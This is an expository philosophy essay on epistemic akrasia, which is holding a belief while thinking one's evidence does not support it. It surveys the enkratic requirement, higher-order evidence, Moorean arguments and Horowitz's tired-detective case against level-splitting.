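# Epistemic akrasia: believing something while thinking one's evidence does not support it

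## What epistemic akrasia is and why it divides philosophers

Epistemic akrasia is believing something, or being confident of it, while also believing that this attitude is irrational or that one's evidence does not support it. Someone who thinks "AI catastrophe is likely, but my evidence probably does not support that" is in this state. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat and the Impossibility of Self-Misleading Evidence* gives a more ordinary example. John believes that he drives better than average, because he has many years of experience and a better crash record than most people he knows. Then he reads in the newspaper that drivers, especially men, tend to overrate their own driving. If he keeps his belief but also takes the report seriously, he may end up thinking, "I am a better driver than average, but my evidence probably does not support that."

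Philosophers disagree about whether a rational person could hold such a pair of beliefs. Some think no rational person ever could. Others think the pair is irrational in ordinary cases but acceptable in a few unusual ones. Still others think that, given some kinds of evidence, a person ought to hold both beliefs.

### Evidence about the world and evidence about oneself

A credence is a degree of confidence, from 0 to 1. John's credence that he drives better than average might be 0.9. Evidence supports a proposition to the degree that it makes the proposition likely. The rational credence in a proposition is the one that a person's total evidence supports, even if she has a different credence or doesn't know what the rational one is. For John, the rational credence could be 0.7 without his knowing that his own is too high.

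Evidentialism is the view that a belief or credence is rational if and only if it matches what the total evidence supports. Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Enkrasia or evidentialism?*, leaves room for a looser version. If the evidence makes a proposition 0.9 likely, any credence close enough to 0.9 is rational on this version.

First-order evidence bears directly on the question, as John's crash record does. Higher-order evidence is about how well a person has reasoned or what her evidence supports. The newspaper report is higher-order evidence because it contains nothing about John's own driving and only gives him a reason to suspect that he has misjudged it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists fatigue, drugs and disagreement with an equally well-informed person as other sources of such suspicion. It adds that a single piece of evidence can bear on several questions,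 so the distinction between the two kinds is not always clear.

Many philosophers hold that higher-order evidence can take away the justification for a belief, which they call higher-order defeat. In a more familiar kind of defeat, a woman learns that a red lamp is shining on a wall and loses her reason to think the wall is red. She can still hold that her eyes gave her a good reason before she knew about the lamp, and that she responded to it properly. By contrast, if John takes the report seriously, he has to doubt whether his record ever supported his belief. This doubt is also specific to him, because a friend who studied the same crash record would not have to worry about a bias in favour of her own driving.

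### From weakness of will to akratic belief

*Akrasia* is a Greek word usually translated as weakness of will. A smoker is akratic when she judges that she ought to refuse a cigarette but lights it anyway. Epistemic akrasia is a similar conflict involving belief instead of action. Coates defines it in *Rational Epistemic Akrasia* as holding a belief that one judges to be irrational or unjustified.

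Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can be in this state. Antill (2019), in *Agency, Akrasia, and the Normative Environment*, reports that some take its supposed absence as a reason to doubt that people exercise agency over their beliefs as they do over their actions. Antill resists this conclusion. Coates grants for the sake of argument that epistemic akrasia occurs and asks whether it can be rational. Most of the dispute has been about this question.

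The comparison with the smoker is imperfect because she gives in to a craving, while John may have looked honestly at both his record and the report and drawn from each the conclusion it seemed to support.

### Versions of the requirement

The enkratic requirement is the claim that rationality forbids epistemic akrasia. Philosophers formulate it in several ways, and an argument against one version may not apply to another.

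Lasonen-Aarnio formulates the requirement as a ban on combining an attitude with the belief that rationality requires one not to have it. John could comply by dropping either his belief about his driving or his belief that this belief is poorly supported, and the requirement does not settle which. She pairs this with a ban on the reverse combination, lacking an attitude while believing that rationality requires it. A juror who thinks she ought to believe the defendant guilty, but does not, violates this second ban. Christensen's *Epistemic Akrasia* mentions the philosopher David Alexander, who thinks the juror's kind of akrasia is permissible on grounds that would not excuse John's. Most of the debate concerns John's kind.

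Christensen frames the requirement in terms of credence. On his sample principle, no maximally rational response to a situation includes both a high credence in p and a high credence that a high credence in p is irrational. Skipper, like many others, frames it in terms of outright belief, and a case of Lasonen-Aarnio's shows that the choice matters. Suppose that believing something takes a credence of at least 0.9, and that a woman knows this. She has narrowed the rational credence in p down to two values: 0.89, which she thinks 0.9 likely to be the right one, and 0.99, which gets the remaining 0.1. A natural policy for someone this unsure is to average the candidates, weighting each by how likely it is to be the right one:

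0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.801 + 0.099 = 0.9

So she adopts a credence of 0.9, which is high enough to count as believing p. But she also believes that the rational credence is 0.89, which is too low for belief, so she believes it is irrational for her to believe p. She is akratic in her outright beliefs, but she does not violate Christensen's principle, because 0.89 is itself a high credence. It is hard to see what she has done wrong, and a defender of the outright version needs to explain her case.

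"My evidence does not support p" and "I ought not to believe p" are also different thoughts. An evidentialist moves from the first to the second without noticing, and Silva (2017), in *Explaining Enkratic Asymmetries*, names several authors who treat the difference as minor. But a religious believer who thinks that faith needs no evidence can admit that her evidence does not support her belief without violating any standard she accepts. For this sort of reason, Lasonen-Aarnio words the requirement in terms of what a person thinks rational. Grajner and Schmidt, in *Defending the Enkratic Requirement*, keep the wording about evidence but narrow it to say that one ought not to believe p on the basis of some evidence while believing that this evidence does not support p.

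Silva argues that the evidential version is false but the other one survives. In his example, Bob considers for the first time the sentence (B): "I do not believe (B)." Bob does not yet believe (B), and he can see that this makes it true. But believing (B) would make it false, so he refrains. Bob therefore rationally believes that his evidence supports (B) and rationally does not believe (B), though he never thinks that he *ought* to believe it. The case is very unusual because it depends on self-reference, and it involves a belief Bob lacks, whereas John's case involves a belief he has. Still, if Silva is right about Bob, the two wordings are not interchangeable.

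Thinking that one's evidence does not support p also differs from thinking that it supports not-p. Evidence that makes rain 0.5 likely supports neither rain nor a dry day. A woman who believes that it will rain but takes her evidence to be neutral thinks, in effect, that her belief goes beyond her evidence. Her position is stranger if she takes her evidence to favour a dry day, because her two beliefs then imply that her evidence is misleading. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, call this a more radical kind of akrasia, and Sophie Horowitz discusses this kind in her argument about a tired detective.

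A sentence that joins the two halves of an akratic pair with a "but" sounds absurd, yet a person can believe both halves without believing the joined sentence. Suppose nobody can rationally believe the joined sentence. Hawthorne and colleagues point out that this rules out holding the two beliefs separately only if a person may always believe whatever follows from things she rationally believes, and this is doubtful. If belief requires a credence of at least 0.9, and two independent propositions each have a probability of 0.9, she may believe each of them, but the probability that both are true is 0.81, which is too low for belief. Worsnip's *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited* discusses the same problem with many more claims, the preface paradox, in which a person has strong evidence for each claim but it is very improbable that all of them are true.

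### Three claims that cannot all be true

The dispute persists because akrasia sits at the meeting point of three claims, each of which is plausible taken alone:

1. Rational belief follows the evidence.
2. Evidence can mislead about what it supports.
3. Akrasia is never rational.

Claim 1 is evidentialism. Misleading evidence is evidence that supports something false, as planted fingerprints do. People can have misleading evidence about almost any matter of fact, and Claim 2 looks like a special case of this, because what a body of evidence supports seems to be a matter of fact too. Claim 3 rests largely on how odd akratic people seem. Grajner and Schmidt cite Worsnip's example of a man who believes that he is extremely attractive to the opposite sex and also believes that his evidence indicates otherwise. Such a man could exist, but he would be hard to make sense of if he saw both beliefs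 clearly and calmly kept them.

To reach the contradiction, suppose that John knows evidentialism to be true.

1. John's total evidence, newspaper report included, decisively supports the belief that he drives better than average. It also gives enough support for a false belief, namely that his evidence does not support the first one. (Claim 2 allows for such a situation.)
2. By claim 1, John must believe that he drives better than average if he is to be rational.
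3. By claim 1 again, he may rationally believe that his evidence does not support this.
4. Since he knows that unsupported beliefs are irrational, he may rationally believe that his belief about his driving is irrational.
5. John can therefore be fully rational while holding a belief and thinking it irrational, which is akrasia.
6. By claim 3, he cannot.

The word "decisively" in the first step matters because Skipper distinguishes evidence that makes a belief permissible from evidence that makes it obligatory. If John's evidence merely permitted the belief about his driving, he could hold either that belief or the low opinion of its support, and the enkratic requirement would forbid only holding both at once. No contradiction would follow. But when the belief is obligatory, John becomes akratic as soon as he adopts the low opinion, which his evidence also permits. So the first and third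 claims together exclude only evidence that is radically misleading about itself, not milder cases.

A more careful theory than evidentialism can still permit akrasia. Lasonen-Aarnio considers a rule on which a person may believe p just in case p is likely enough on her evidence and the probability that p is *not* likely enough is no more than 0.5. Suppose p is likely enough on someone's evidence and that second probability is 0.3, so she satisfies the rule. Her evidence might still be misleading one level further up, and make it 0.95 likely that the second probability is above 0.5. If she knows the rule, she then has strong evidence that she is breaking it, and her belief that she is breaking it may also satisfy the rule. In that case, the rule permits her to be akratic, because she may believe p while also believing that the rule forbids it.

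Field (2017), in *It's OK to Make Mistakes*, finds a similar conflict among three claims that don't mention evidence. The claims are that rational requirements apply to everyone in every situation, that the enkratic requirement is one of them, and that a person can be rationally mistaken about any subject, including what rationality requires. The problem arises for any theory that allows reasonable false beliefs about what is reasonable, so evidentialism is probably not its main source.

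### Which claim to give up

Silva (2018), in *Can Worsnip's Strategy Solve the Puzzle of Misleading Higher-Order Apparent Evidence?*, observes that every available solution looks startling because each rejects something intuitive. The main solutions, applied to John's case, are as follows.

- Steadfast philosophers give up claim 2: John should go on believing that he drives better than average and that his evidence supports this, and dismiss the report.
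- Conciliatory philosophers think that the report defeats John's belief and that he should lose confidence, and they give up claim 2 if they hold that his total evidence no longer supports the belief, or claim 1 if they hold that he must set some of his evidence aside.
- Level-splitting philosophers give up claim 3, because they think that John's belief about his driving should follow his first-order evidence and his belief about his own rationality should follow the report, even if the result is akratic.
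- Fixed-point philosophers give up claim 2 where it would permit rational mistakes about rationality, which Michael Titelbaum's Fixed Point Thesis excludes.
- Two-standard philosophers give up the assumption that "rational" means the same in claims 1 and 3, so that John can meet one standard by following his evidence and another by keeping his beliefs coherent, but cannot always meet both.

Worsnip belongs to the last group. He used to think that when the two standards conflict, there is no answer to what a person should do, all things considered. He now thinks that coherence takes precedence when higher-order evidence is misleading.

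The groups are not uniform, and the conciliatory one in particular is divided over claim 3. Christensen considers a medical resident who has been awake for 30 hours and knows that she tends to miscalculate dosages when tired. He thinks she should lose confidence in the dosage she has just worked out, even if it is correct. He finds it plainly irrational for her to stay confident while conceding that her confidence is probably irrational. Yet he also argues that an akratic response is the most rational one in other situations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several proposed principles for taking higher-order evidence into account also allow some akrasia. A philosopher can therefore hold that John should doubt his driving and still reject the enkratic requirement.

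## Saying "it is true, but I should not believe it": arguments for the enkratic requirement

A woman says sincerely, "It is raining, but it is irrational for me to believe that." The second half of her sentence seems to take back the first, though she hasn't contradicted herself, since it can rain whether or not she has good grounds for thinking so. Many defenders of the enkratic requirement start from this oddity and compare it with a puzzle noticed by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who imagined a man announcing that he went to the pictures last Tuesday but does not believe that he did. Green and Williams explain in *Moore's Paradox, Truth and Accuracy* that Moore called this a paradox because the announcement is absurd even though what the man says about himself might be true.

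### From absurd assertions to irrational beliefs

The argument from Moore's paradox to the enkratic requirement goes roughly as follows.

1. It is absurd to assert "p, but it is irrational for me to believe p", although the sentence could be true.
2. The best explanation is that nobody can rationally believe what the sentence states.
3. So nobody can rationally believe p while also believing that it is irrational for her to believe p.

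The second step needs a link between speech and belief. Smithies (2012), in *Moore's Paradox and the Accessibility of Justification*, takes one from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, who held that believing a Moorean sentence is as bad as asserting it. If the man at the pictures had only broken a rule of conversation, he could fix the problem by keeping his thought to himself, but it seems that he can't. Shoemaker concluded that the problem is in the belief, and that if we cannot coherently believe something, we cannot coherently assert it.

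But this principle goes from belief to assertion, and the argument needs one that goes from assertion to belief. Hawthorne and colleagues point out that inferences in that direction sometimes fail badly. I can rationally believe both that my host is disingenuous and that I would never say so, but I would look silly if I said both things aloud, because the clash comes from saying them and not from believing them.

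They also suspect that assertion has stricter norms than belief. "The train leaves at noon, though I'm not certain" sounds worse than "Sally believes the train leaves at noon, though she's not certain." One explanation is that a speaker ought to know or be sure of what she asserts, while a believer may be less sure. On some views, suspecting something already counts as believing it. The woman at the window could then believe that it is raining, suspect that this belief is irrational, and keep it while she goes outside to check. If she instead asserted that it is raining and that her belief is irrational, she would present both questions as settled.

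This reply works well if belief can be tentative, but less well if belief must be strong. Someone who is nearly certain that it is raining, and nearly certain that she ought not to be so confident of it, still seems to be in an odd position even if she says nothing. A defender of the enkratic requirement can appeal to this oddness directly, without any premise about speech.

Believing a conjunction also differs from believing its two halves separately, and an argument from knowledge shows how much the difference can matter. Assume that it is rational to believe only what one could possibly know, and that whoever knows something believes it rationally. Suppose the woman knows that it is raining and that it is irrational for her to believe that it is. She knows the first half, so her belief in it is rational. She also knows the second half, which must therefore be true, so her belief in the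 first half is not rational. Her belief can't be both, so nobody can know the conjunction, and therefore nobody can rationally believe it. The argument doesn't rule out two separate beliefs, because each half might be knowable by itself.

Its first assumption is also doubtful. Someone who holds one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery can be 0.99 confident in the conjunction "I will lose and I don't know that I will lose." Nobody could know this conjunction either, as Hawthorne and colleagues observe, but her confidence in it seems rational.

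### Smithies on access to one's own justification

Smithies traces the absurdity to the nature of justification. A person has justification to believe something, in his sense, when believing it would be the most reasonable attitude for her to take, whether or not she takes it. According to his accessibility thesis, she always has access to facts of this kind. Writing J for "she has justification to believe that", the thesis is:

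Jp if and only if JJp

not-Jp if and only if J(not-Jp)

If the thesis is true, the woman at the window can never have justification for both halves of her sentence. By the second line, if she has justification to believe that she lacks justification for the first half, then she does lack it.

He argues for the thesis by considering a case that would violate it. If someone had justification to believe that it is raining and also to believe that she has no such justification, she would have justification for two beliefs that cannot rationally go together, as the Moorean sentence shows. Nobody can have justification for such a pair, so the case is impossible. Similar arguments cover the other parts of the thesis.

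This argument will not persuade someone who finds the pair acceptable, since it assumes that the pair is irrational. But it does show what that premise commits people to. In Laurence BonJour's example, Maud is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no reason to think so and has seen a great deal of scientific evidence that clairvoyance is impossible. Her power leads her to believe that the President is in New York. Reliabilists, who think that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, must either call Maud's belief justified, although she has every reason to think it is not, or add a condition to their theory. Smithies argues that adding a condition helps only if it amounts to accepting his thesis.

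Smithies considers a possible way out at length. A football fan has strong evidence that his team will lose but can't bring himself to believe it. His evidence therefore supports "my team will lose, and I don't believe it." If he came to believe this, its second half would be false and he would lose his evidence for it. Perhaps akratic pairs are similar, and the woman's belief that she shouldn't believe in the rain destroys her justification for believing in it. Michael Bergmann holds a view of this sort. Smithies replies that a groundless doubt about a belief can make the belief itself unjustified without changing what one has justification to believe, and that the reasonable response is to drop the doubt. So Bergmann's view doesn't explain why the two attitudes clash.

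The accessibility thesis describes only an ideal. Smithies accepts that the logician Gottlob Frege was justified by ordinary standards in believing an axiom that Bertrand Russell later showed to be faulty, but says that Frege was not ideally justified. John, who thinks highly of his driving, might likewise be reasonable by ordinary standards but fall short of the ideal.

### Keeping the requirement without perfect access

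Many philosophers reject the accessibility thesis because they think people sometimes cannot tell what evidence they have. In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow agrees, shows how quickly this view leads to akrasia, and then tries to block the last step of that argument.

In his example, a woman faces a wall that she knows to be either red or white with a red light shining on it. It is in fact white. If it were red, she would see that it was, and her evidence would make this certain. As things are, her evidence is only that the wall looks red, which makes it 0.9 likely to be red. But she can't tell which of these two bodies of evidence she has. There is a 0.1 chance that the rational credence is 0.9 and a 0.9 chance that it is 1, so her best estimate of it is:

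0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.99

If she follows her evidence, she is 0.9 confident that the wall is red while estimating that she ought to be 0.99 confident. Salow counts this as akrasia, because her credence differs from her estimate of the rational one. The two also differ at other values. If the look of the wall supports its being red to degree x, the estimate is 2x − x², which equals x only when x is 0 or 1. When x is 0.5, for example, the estimate is 0.75.

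He responds by denying that a person can always adopt the state that her evidence supports and still be following her evidence. The football fan can't, because his evidence changes when he forms the belief. In the case of the wall, the standard for counting something as evidence changes. If the woman takes the possibility of trick lighting seriously, she won't treat "the wall is red" as part of her evidence until she has checked the light. By this standard, her evidence supports a credence of exactly 0.9, and she knows it. If she doesn't take the possibility seriously, she believes that the wall is red and that she can see that it is, which makes her mistaken but not akratic. So people's evidence sometimes differs from what they have reason to think it is, but no rational person can suspect, at the time, that this is happening to her.

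This may sound like a trick with the word "evidence", but Salow answers that the standard by which the woman guides her beliefs has shifted, and that breaking a standard one no longer accepts involves no tension. I find this fairly convincing for the wall case. But he sees no obvious way to extend the solution to people with misleading evidence about what their evidence supports. John is one of them, since his doubt is about what his crash record shows, not what the record is.

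### Minds that make no sense to themselves

Other arguments start from how the akratic person sees herself. Andersen (2024), in *Logical Akrasia*, holds that her fault is believing against her own standards. Clayton Littlejohn finds such a person hard to understand and thinks she would find herself hard to understand too. He also doubts that rationality could approve of her believing that she is required to believe p and then require her not to believe p.

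Worsnip treats coherence as a standard of its own and builds his account of it around this kind of failure. Someone who denies that humans are changing the climate may be perfectly coherent, even though her beliefs go against her evidence. Grajner and Schmidt report that, on his account, attitudes are incoherent when anyone who holds them is disposed to give one up once she is fully aware of holding them all.

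In one of Worsnip's cases, coherence and evidence conflict. The detective Miss Marple and her great-niece Mabel search a house after a murder, and the clues point to nobody in particular. Miss Marple, who is famously good at reading clues, makes a mistake and tells Mabel that they support believing that the vicar did it. Her remark is some evidence that the vicar is guilty, but it is better evidence about what the clues support. Worsnip compares her to an infallible oracle that speaks only about what a person's evidence supports. If the oracle says that Mabel's evidence points to the vicar, Mabel can be certain that it does, but not that he is guilty, because evidence can mislead. So in some version of the case, Mabel's total evidence should require her both to believe that it supports the vicar's guilt and to suspend judgment about his guilt. Coherence forbids this combination, so she can't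 both be coherent and follow her evidence.

Worsnip puts coherence first because Mabel would have an excuse for not following the evidence but none for being incoherent.

- Mabel cannot know what situation she is in. She would have to know that her evidence does not support the vicar's guilt, and her evidence supports the opposite. But she can see that it is incoherent to think the evidence requires a belief and not hold it.
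- Even if she suspended judgment, she could not do so as a proper response to the clues while thinking that they require belief. She would be like a man who keeps a lunch appointment only because he thinks that tornadoes strike people who break promises. He does what the promise requires without understanding why it requires it.

The argument depends on the step from Mabel's having an excuse to a claim about what she ought to do. A person with an excuse for breaking a promise has still broken it, and a level-splitter could say the same of Mabel if she chose coherence over evidence. Worsnip says only that there is "a good sense" in which she ought to be coherent. Coherence also leaves open whether she should accuse the vicar or stop trusting her great-aunt's remark.

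### What it takes to base a belief on evidence

Grajner and Schmidt accept that akratic people are hard to understand but doubt that this alone shows that such people ought to change. They try to find a plainer fault in how people base beliefs on evidence.

Grajner and Schmidt use an example from John Turri in which two basketball fans believe that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the two teams will play. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. The first fan sees that this follows, while the second draws conclusions at random from any two things he believes and happens to get this one right. Only the first fan's conclusion is well founded, because only he appreciates how his reasons support it. They argue that a reflective adult's appreciation includes a belief that the evidence supports the conclusion. He need not be thinking about that belief at the time, just as most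 people who know that the square root of 256 is 16 are not thinking about it.

If John properly bases his belief about his driving on his crash record, he believes, at least in the background, that the record supports it. If he is akratic, he also believes that the record does not support it. He therefore has two contradictory beliefs, which most philosophers agree is irrational, whatever they think of akrasia.

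A level-splitter will probably deny that appreciating evidence always involves such a belief. Grajner and Schmidt allow that young children can respond properly to evidence before they have the concept of evidence, so they need to explain why adults can't sometimes do the same. They answer that adults who have the concept can't help using it. This seems plausible for someone reasoning calmly, but less so for John, whose newspaper may have made him stop believing that his record supports his conclusion. If it has, they can reply that he no longer bases his belief on the record in the right way, so he would avoid the contradiction only by holding a badly founded belief.

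*Misleading Higher-Order Evidence and Rationality*, a 2023 paper, defends the related view that a person can never rationally hold the belief "p, but my evidence doesn't support p", even if her evidence supports it. Such evidence makes the conjunction rational to believe in one sense, but she cannot hold the belief rationally because she cannot base it on that evidence by inference. This would let evidentialists admit that evidence can mislead about what it supports without having to approve of anyone who believes the conjunction.

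Grajner and Schmidt have a second argument, which I find weaker. They say that irrational beliefs are impermissible, and that a rational belief must both rest on evidence and cohere with the person's other attitudes. Akratic beliefs don't cohere, so they are impermissible. But their notion of coherence already includes agreement between a person's beliefs and her views about what she should believe, so anyone who rejects the enkratic requirement will also reject the premise that rational beliefs must cohere in this sense.

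### People who are wrong about what they believe

In the cases so far, the akratic person knows what she believes, but Hawthorne and colleagues construct several in which she doesn't. In "Good News", an oracle tells a woman that if she believes p, rationality requires her to believe it, and if she doesn't, rationality forbids it. She is relieved, because either way she is doing what rationality requires. She thinks that she believes p, and concludes that rationality requires this belief. In fact, she doesn't believe p. She therefore lacks a belief that she thinks is required, which makes her akratic, yet she has no sense of failing by her own standards and seems to have reasoned well.

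In another case, a baseball fan is 0.79 confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series, and knows that this is exactly how confident she should be. She reasonably thinks that a credence of 0.75 is enough for belief, but the true threshold is 0.8. So she thinks that she ought to believe they will, and that she does believe it, but her confidence is just too low to count as belief. The case also answers Littlejohn's doubt about how it could be rational to think that a belief is required but irrational to hold it, because to acquire the belief she would have to become more confident than her evidence allows.

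Both women lack a belief, as the juror in the previous section did. A third case has the same form as John's. A man has read in ancient philosophy that knowledge excludes belief. He knows that his wife is a good person, thinks it important that he knows this, and concludes that he ought not to believe it. But knowing something involves believing it, so he has the belief he thinks he shouldn't have.

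Moorean sentences, such as "It is true, but I should not believe it", are a poor guide to people who are unaware of what they believe. Someone who doesn't realise that she believes p will rarely assert p, so almost everyone who asserts such a sentence knows that she believes p.

Defenders of the requirement can respond in different ways. Smithies has since argued that rational thinkers know all their beliefs, a claim that Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, calls striking and important to his larger project. If he is right, the woman in "Good News" is not ideally rational. Grajner and Schmidt concede that we may not want to criticise people who are confused or deceived about their own minds, and direct their argument at people who see their situation clearly. Worsnip cannot make this concession as easily. If the woman in "Good News" saw that she did not believe p,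 she would at once stop thinking that rationality required her to believe it. His test therefore seems to count her as incoherent, which is rather harsh.

Limiting the requirement to people who know what they believe seems to me a small concession, because most of the dispute is about people like John and the woman at the window, who do know what they believe.

### Field on requirement and appraisal

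Field, in *Giving Up the Enkratic Principle*, thinks that the usual arguments confuse whether a person has the attitudes that rationality requires with whether she deserves blame. Ethicists already separate these questions. Someone who steps on your toe in a crowded lift, without knowing it is there, has done what she was required not to do, but you would not blame her. A shopkeeper who charges fair prices only because cheating would lose him customers does what is required but deserves no praise for it.

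Her main case is a first-year student whose logic teacher believes that some contradictions are true. After a term of excellent but misleading arguments, the student comes to think that rationality sometimes requires people to believe contradictions. On her way out of class, she sees some graffiti: "The writing on this wall is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Everything she has learned suggests that she ought to accept a contradiction about it. Let us assume that rationality in fact forbids this. Then three claims conflict, in a version of the puzzle from her 2017 paper:

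1. What rationality requires does not depend on the student's perspective, so she must not believe the contradiction.
2. She must believe what her total evidence supports, including that rationality requires her to believe the contradiction.
3. By the enkratic requirement, she must either believe the contradiction or stop thinking that she is required to.

Field gives up the third. The student should then refuse to believe the contradiction while thinking that rationality requires her to believe it. This position is uncomfortable, but a person can at least be in it, whereas nobody can both believe and not believe the same thing. In standard logics of obligation, if a person must both believe and not believe something, then she must do everything.

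If the student instead follows her teacher and accepts the contradiction, she breaks a requirement but deserves no blame, since she has trusted an apparent expert and followed good arguments. For Field, matching one's beliefs to one's views about what one ought to believe is a fallible sign that one is blameless. The oddity of "It is raining, but I ought not to believe it" therefore doesn't settle whether there is an enkratic requirement. We may be uncomfortable because the speaker has broken a requirement or because she seems open to blame, and the intuition is too coarse for us to tell which.

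This weakens the Moorean argument but does not refute the requirement, because the speaker could be at fault in both ways. Grajner and Schmidt make this point against Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks that akratic people have bad dispositions but are not thereby irrational. Similarly, a basketball player who deliberately shoves an opponent both shows poor sportsmanship and breaks the rules. Christensen agrees that typical akratic beliefs are irrational but denies that akrasia itself makes them irrational.

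Field therefore needs her second argument, which compares what we lose by giving up each claim. If we drop the first of her three claims, almost any belief can be rational for someone with enough misleading support for it. If we drop the second, we lose the link between rationality and evidence that most theories of rational belief share. She thinks we lose much less by giving up the enkratic requirement, because the distinction between requirement and appraisal still explains why it seemed attractive. A defender of the requirement who finds the woman at the window plainly irrational, and not just open to blame, will disagree.

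## The tired detective: Horowitz's argument against level-splitting

Sam, a police detective, is working late to identify a jewel thief. There are many suspects, and he knows that his evidence is good and will strongly support one of them. After hours of studying it, he is confident that Lucy is the thief and that his evidence points to her, and he has read the evidence correctly. Then he phones his partner, Alex, who can tell that he has been up all night. She tells him that nine of his last ten late-night conclusions came from sloppy reasoning. He always feels sure, she says, but he is almost always wrong about what the evidence supports, so it probably doesn't support Lucy this time. Sam had never thought about his record, but he has good reason to trust Alex, and he believes her.

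This case, Sleepy Detective, is the main example in Sophie Horowitz's argument against level-splitting. In *Evidence as a guide to truth*, Horowitz (2014) argues that epistemic akrasia "licenses bad reasoning and irrational action". She goes beyond the Moorean argument, which is only about how odd an akratic person sounds, and asks what such a person would infer and do.

### Three answers to Alex

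On the steadfast view, Sam should go on believing both that Lucy is the thief and that his evidence supports this. Sliwa and Horowitz describe one motive for this view in *Respecting All The Evidence*. A person can work out what a body of evidence supports by reasoning alone, and if she does so correctly, she can be certain of the answer, whatever anyone tells her about her abilities. But then Sam would have to answer Alex, "I'm usually hopeless at this hour, but not tonight, because the evidence points to Lucy and that is what I concluded," even though he would have felt just as sure on the nine nights when he was wrong.

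Conciliatory philosophers think Sam should lose confidence both in Lucy's guilt and in his reading of the evidence. To work out how much, Sliwa and Horowitz use the case of Anton, an anaesthetist who has correctly concluded from complicated medical evidence that his patient needs dose B, not dose A. The hospital's chef then confesses that he put mind-altering mushrooms in Anton's frittata, and says that doctors in this condition choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The mushrooms were ordinary porcini, but neither man knows this. Sliwa and Horowitz think that Anton's confidence in dose B should fall to 0.6.

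To get this result, Sliwa and Horowitz propose Evidential Calibration, the principle that a person's confidence in whatever her evidence actually favours should equal her expected reliability in judging the matter. A simpler rule, that she should be as confident in her conclusion as she expects to be reliable, would also give this result. But Anton's colleague Anna would satisfy that rule despite misreading the same evidence, because she hears the same confession and ends up 0.6 confident in dose A. She violates Evidential Calibration because the evidence favours B.

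Many conciliatory philosophers would also ask Sam to set aside tonight's codes and letters while he decides how far to trust himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that otherwise a person could always dismiss doubts about their reasoning by relying on that same reasoning.

A level-splitting philosopher tells Sam to stay confident that Lucy did it, because Alex has said nothing about Lucy and the letters are as incriminating as before. But Sam should also accept what Alex says about his reasoning, so he ends up thinking, "Lucy is the thief, but my evidence doesn't support that." This answer is attractive because Sam ignores nothing he has learned. Level-splitters see no reason why his opinion about the theft, which the letters bear on, should have to match his opinion about his own reasoning, which Alex's remark bears on. They add that ethics has similar gaps, since a woman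 may have a duty while having every reason to think that she doesn't.

Level-splitting can be more or less extreme. Leon's *Has Horowitz Split Level-Splitting?* describes a moderate version, in which Sam thinks only that his evidence doesn't justify being as confident as he is in Lucy's guilt. In the extreme version, he thinks that it doesn't support her guilt at all, or even that it supports her innocence. The details of the case push him towards thinking that it supports her innocence, because he knows that it strongly supports the guilt of one suspect. If that suspect isn't Lucy, it is someone else, and since he is looking for a single thief, strong evidence of someone else's guilt is evidence that Lucy is innocent.

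### Concluding that the evidence is misleading

If Lucy is guilty and Sam's evidence supports her innocence, then his evidence is misleading. Horowitz argues that a level-splitter has to let Sam draw this conclusion, and that Sam would be unjustified in drawing it.

Suppose that he is 0.9 confident that Lucy did it and 0.9 confident that his evidence supports her innocence. Each of these beliefs then has a 0.1 chance of being false, by his own lights, so the chance that at least one of them is false is at most 0.2. He must therefore be at least this confident that both are true:

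0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8

So Sam should be at least 0.8 confident that his evidence points away from the real thief. This would make sense if he had heard that somebody forged the letters to protect Lucy. But Alex has told him only that he reasons badly when tired, and tiredness makes a detective misread clues without making the clues misleading. Horowitz also describes a variant in which Alex falsely tells Sam that someone has put a mind-altering drug in his coffee. It would be bizarre for Sam to infer from this that the clues in a jewel theft point to the wrong person.

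A second calculation shows what he would believe if he kept a normal trust in evidence. Suppose he thinks that evidence as strong as his points to the real culprit 95 times out of 100. Having heard Alex, he is 0.1 confident that it points to Lucy and 0.9 confident that it points to someone else. If it points to Lucy, she is 0.95 likely to be guilty, and if it points to someone else, she is at most 0.05 likely to be guilty. His confidence in her guilt should then be at most:

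0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14

If Sam trusts Alex and also trusts evidence in the usual way, he can no longer be confident that Lucy is guilty. He can stay 0.9 confident only by deciding that this body of evidence is probably misleading. Horowitz appeals to the fact that a detective's evidence is usually "truth-guiding", and she allows rational akrasia only in unusual situations where a person expects the evidence not to be. Christensen credits her with this contrast and uses it to explain why the exhausted medical resident should not trust her dosage. The resident's evidence that her confidence is irrational is also evidence that the dosage is wrong.

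Level-splitters have several replies. Hawthorne and colleagues point out that Horowitz assumes, at least for cases like this one, that Sam may believe whatever follows from two things he rationally believes. This assumption can fail here, as it can with other conjunctions. If belief requires a credence of 0.9, Sam can have a credence of 0.9 that Lucy is guilty and 0.9 that his evidence supports her innocence, but only 0.8 that both are true. He then believes each claim but does not believe that his evidence is misleading.

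This reply works for outright belief but doesn't help much with degrees of confidence, because a credence of 0.8 is still very high for a claim that Sam has been given no reason to accept. The reply is better if he is less confident, since credences of 0.7 in each half require him to be only 0.4 confident that his evidence misleads him, and credences of 0.6 require only 0.2. So Horowitz's argument is strong against anyone who thinks Sam should be very confident on both levels, and Alex's figure of nine in ten makes it hard for a level-splitter to say he should be less confident than that.

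Leon replies that self-doubt need not show that one's evidence points the wrong way. Someone who reads a file after several drinks may become unsure what it supports without concluding that it supports the opposite of what she thought. Sam could likewise have no opinion about what his evidence supports, or wait until morning to decide.

This description fits many people who doubt themselves. John, for instance, may suspect that his crash record shows nothing either way. But it doesn't fit Sam, who knows that his evidence strongly supports some suspect's guilt and thinks that suspect is probably not Lucy. To follow Leon's advice, Sam would have to give up one of these beliefs, and he has good reason to hold both. Leon also suggests that Sam might become less confident of Lucy's guilt, but that is the conciliatory answer, so a level-splitter who accepts it has conceded the case.

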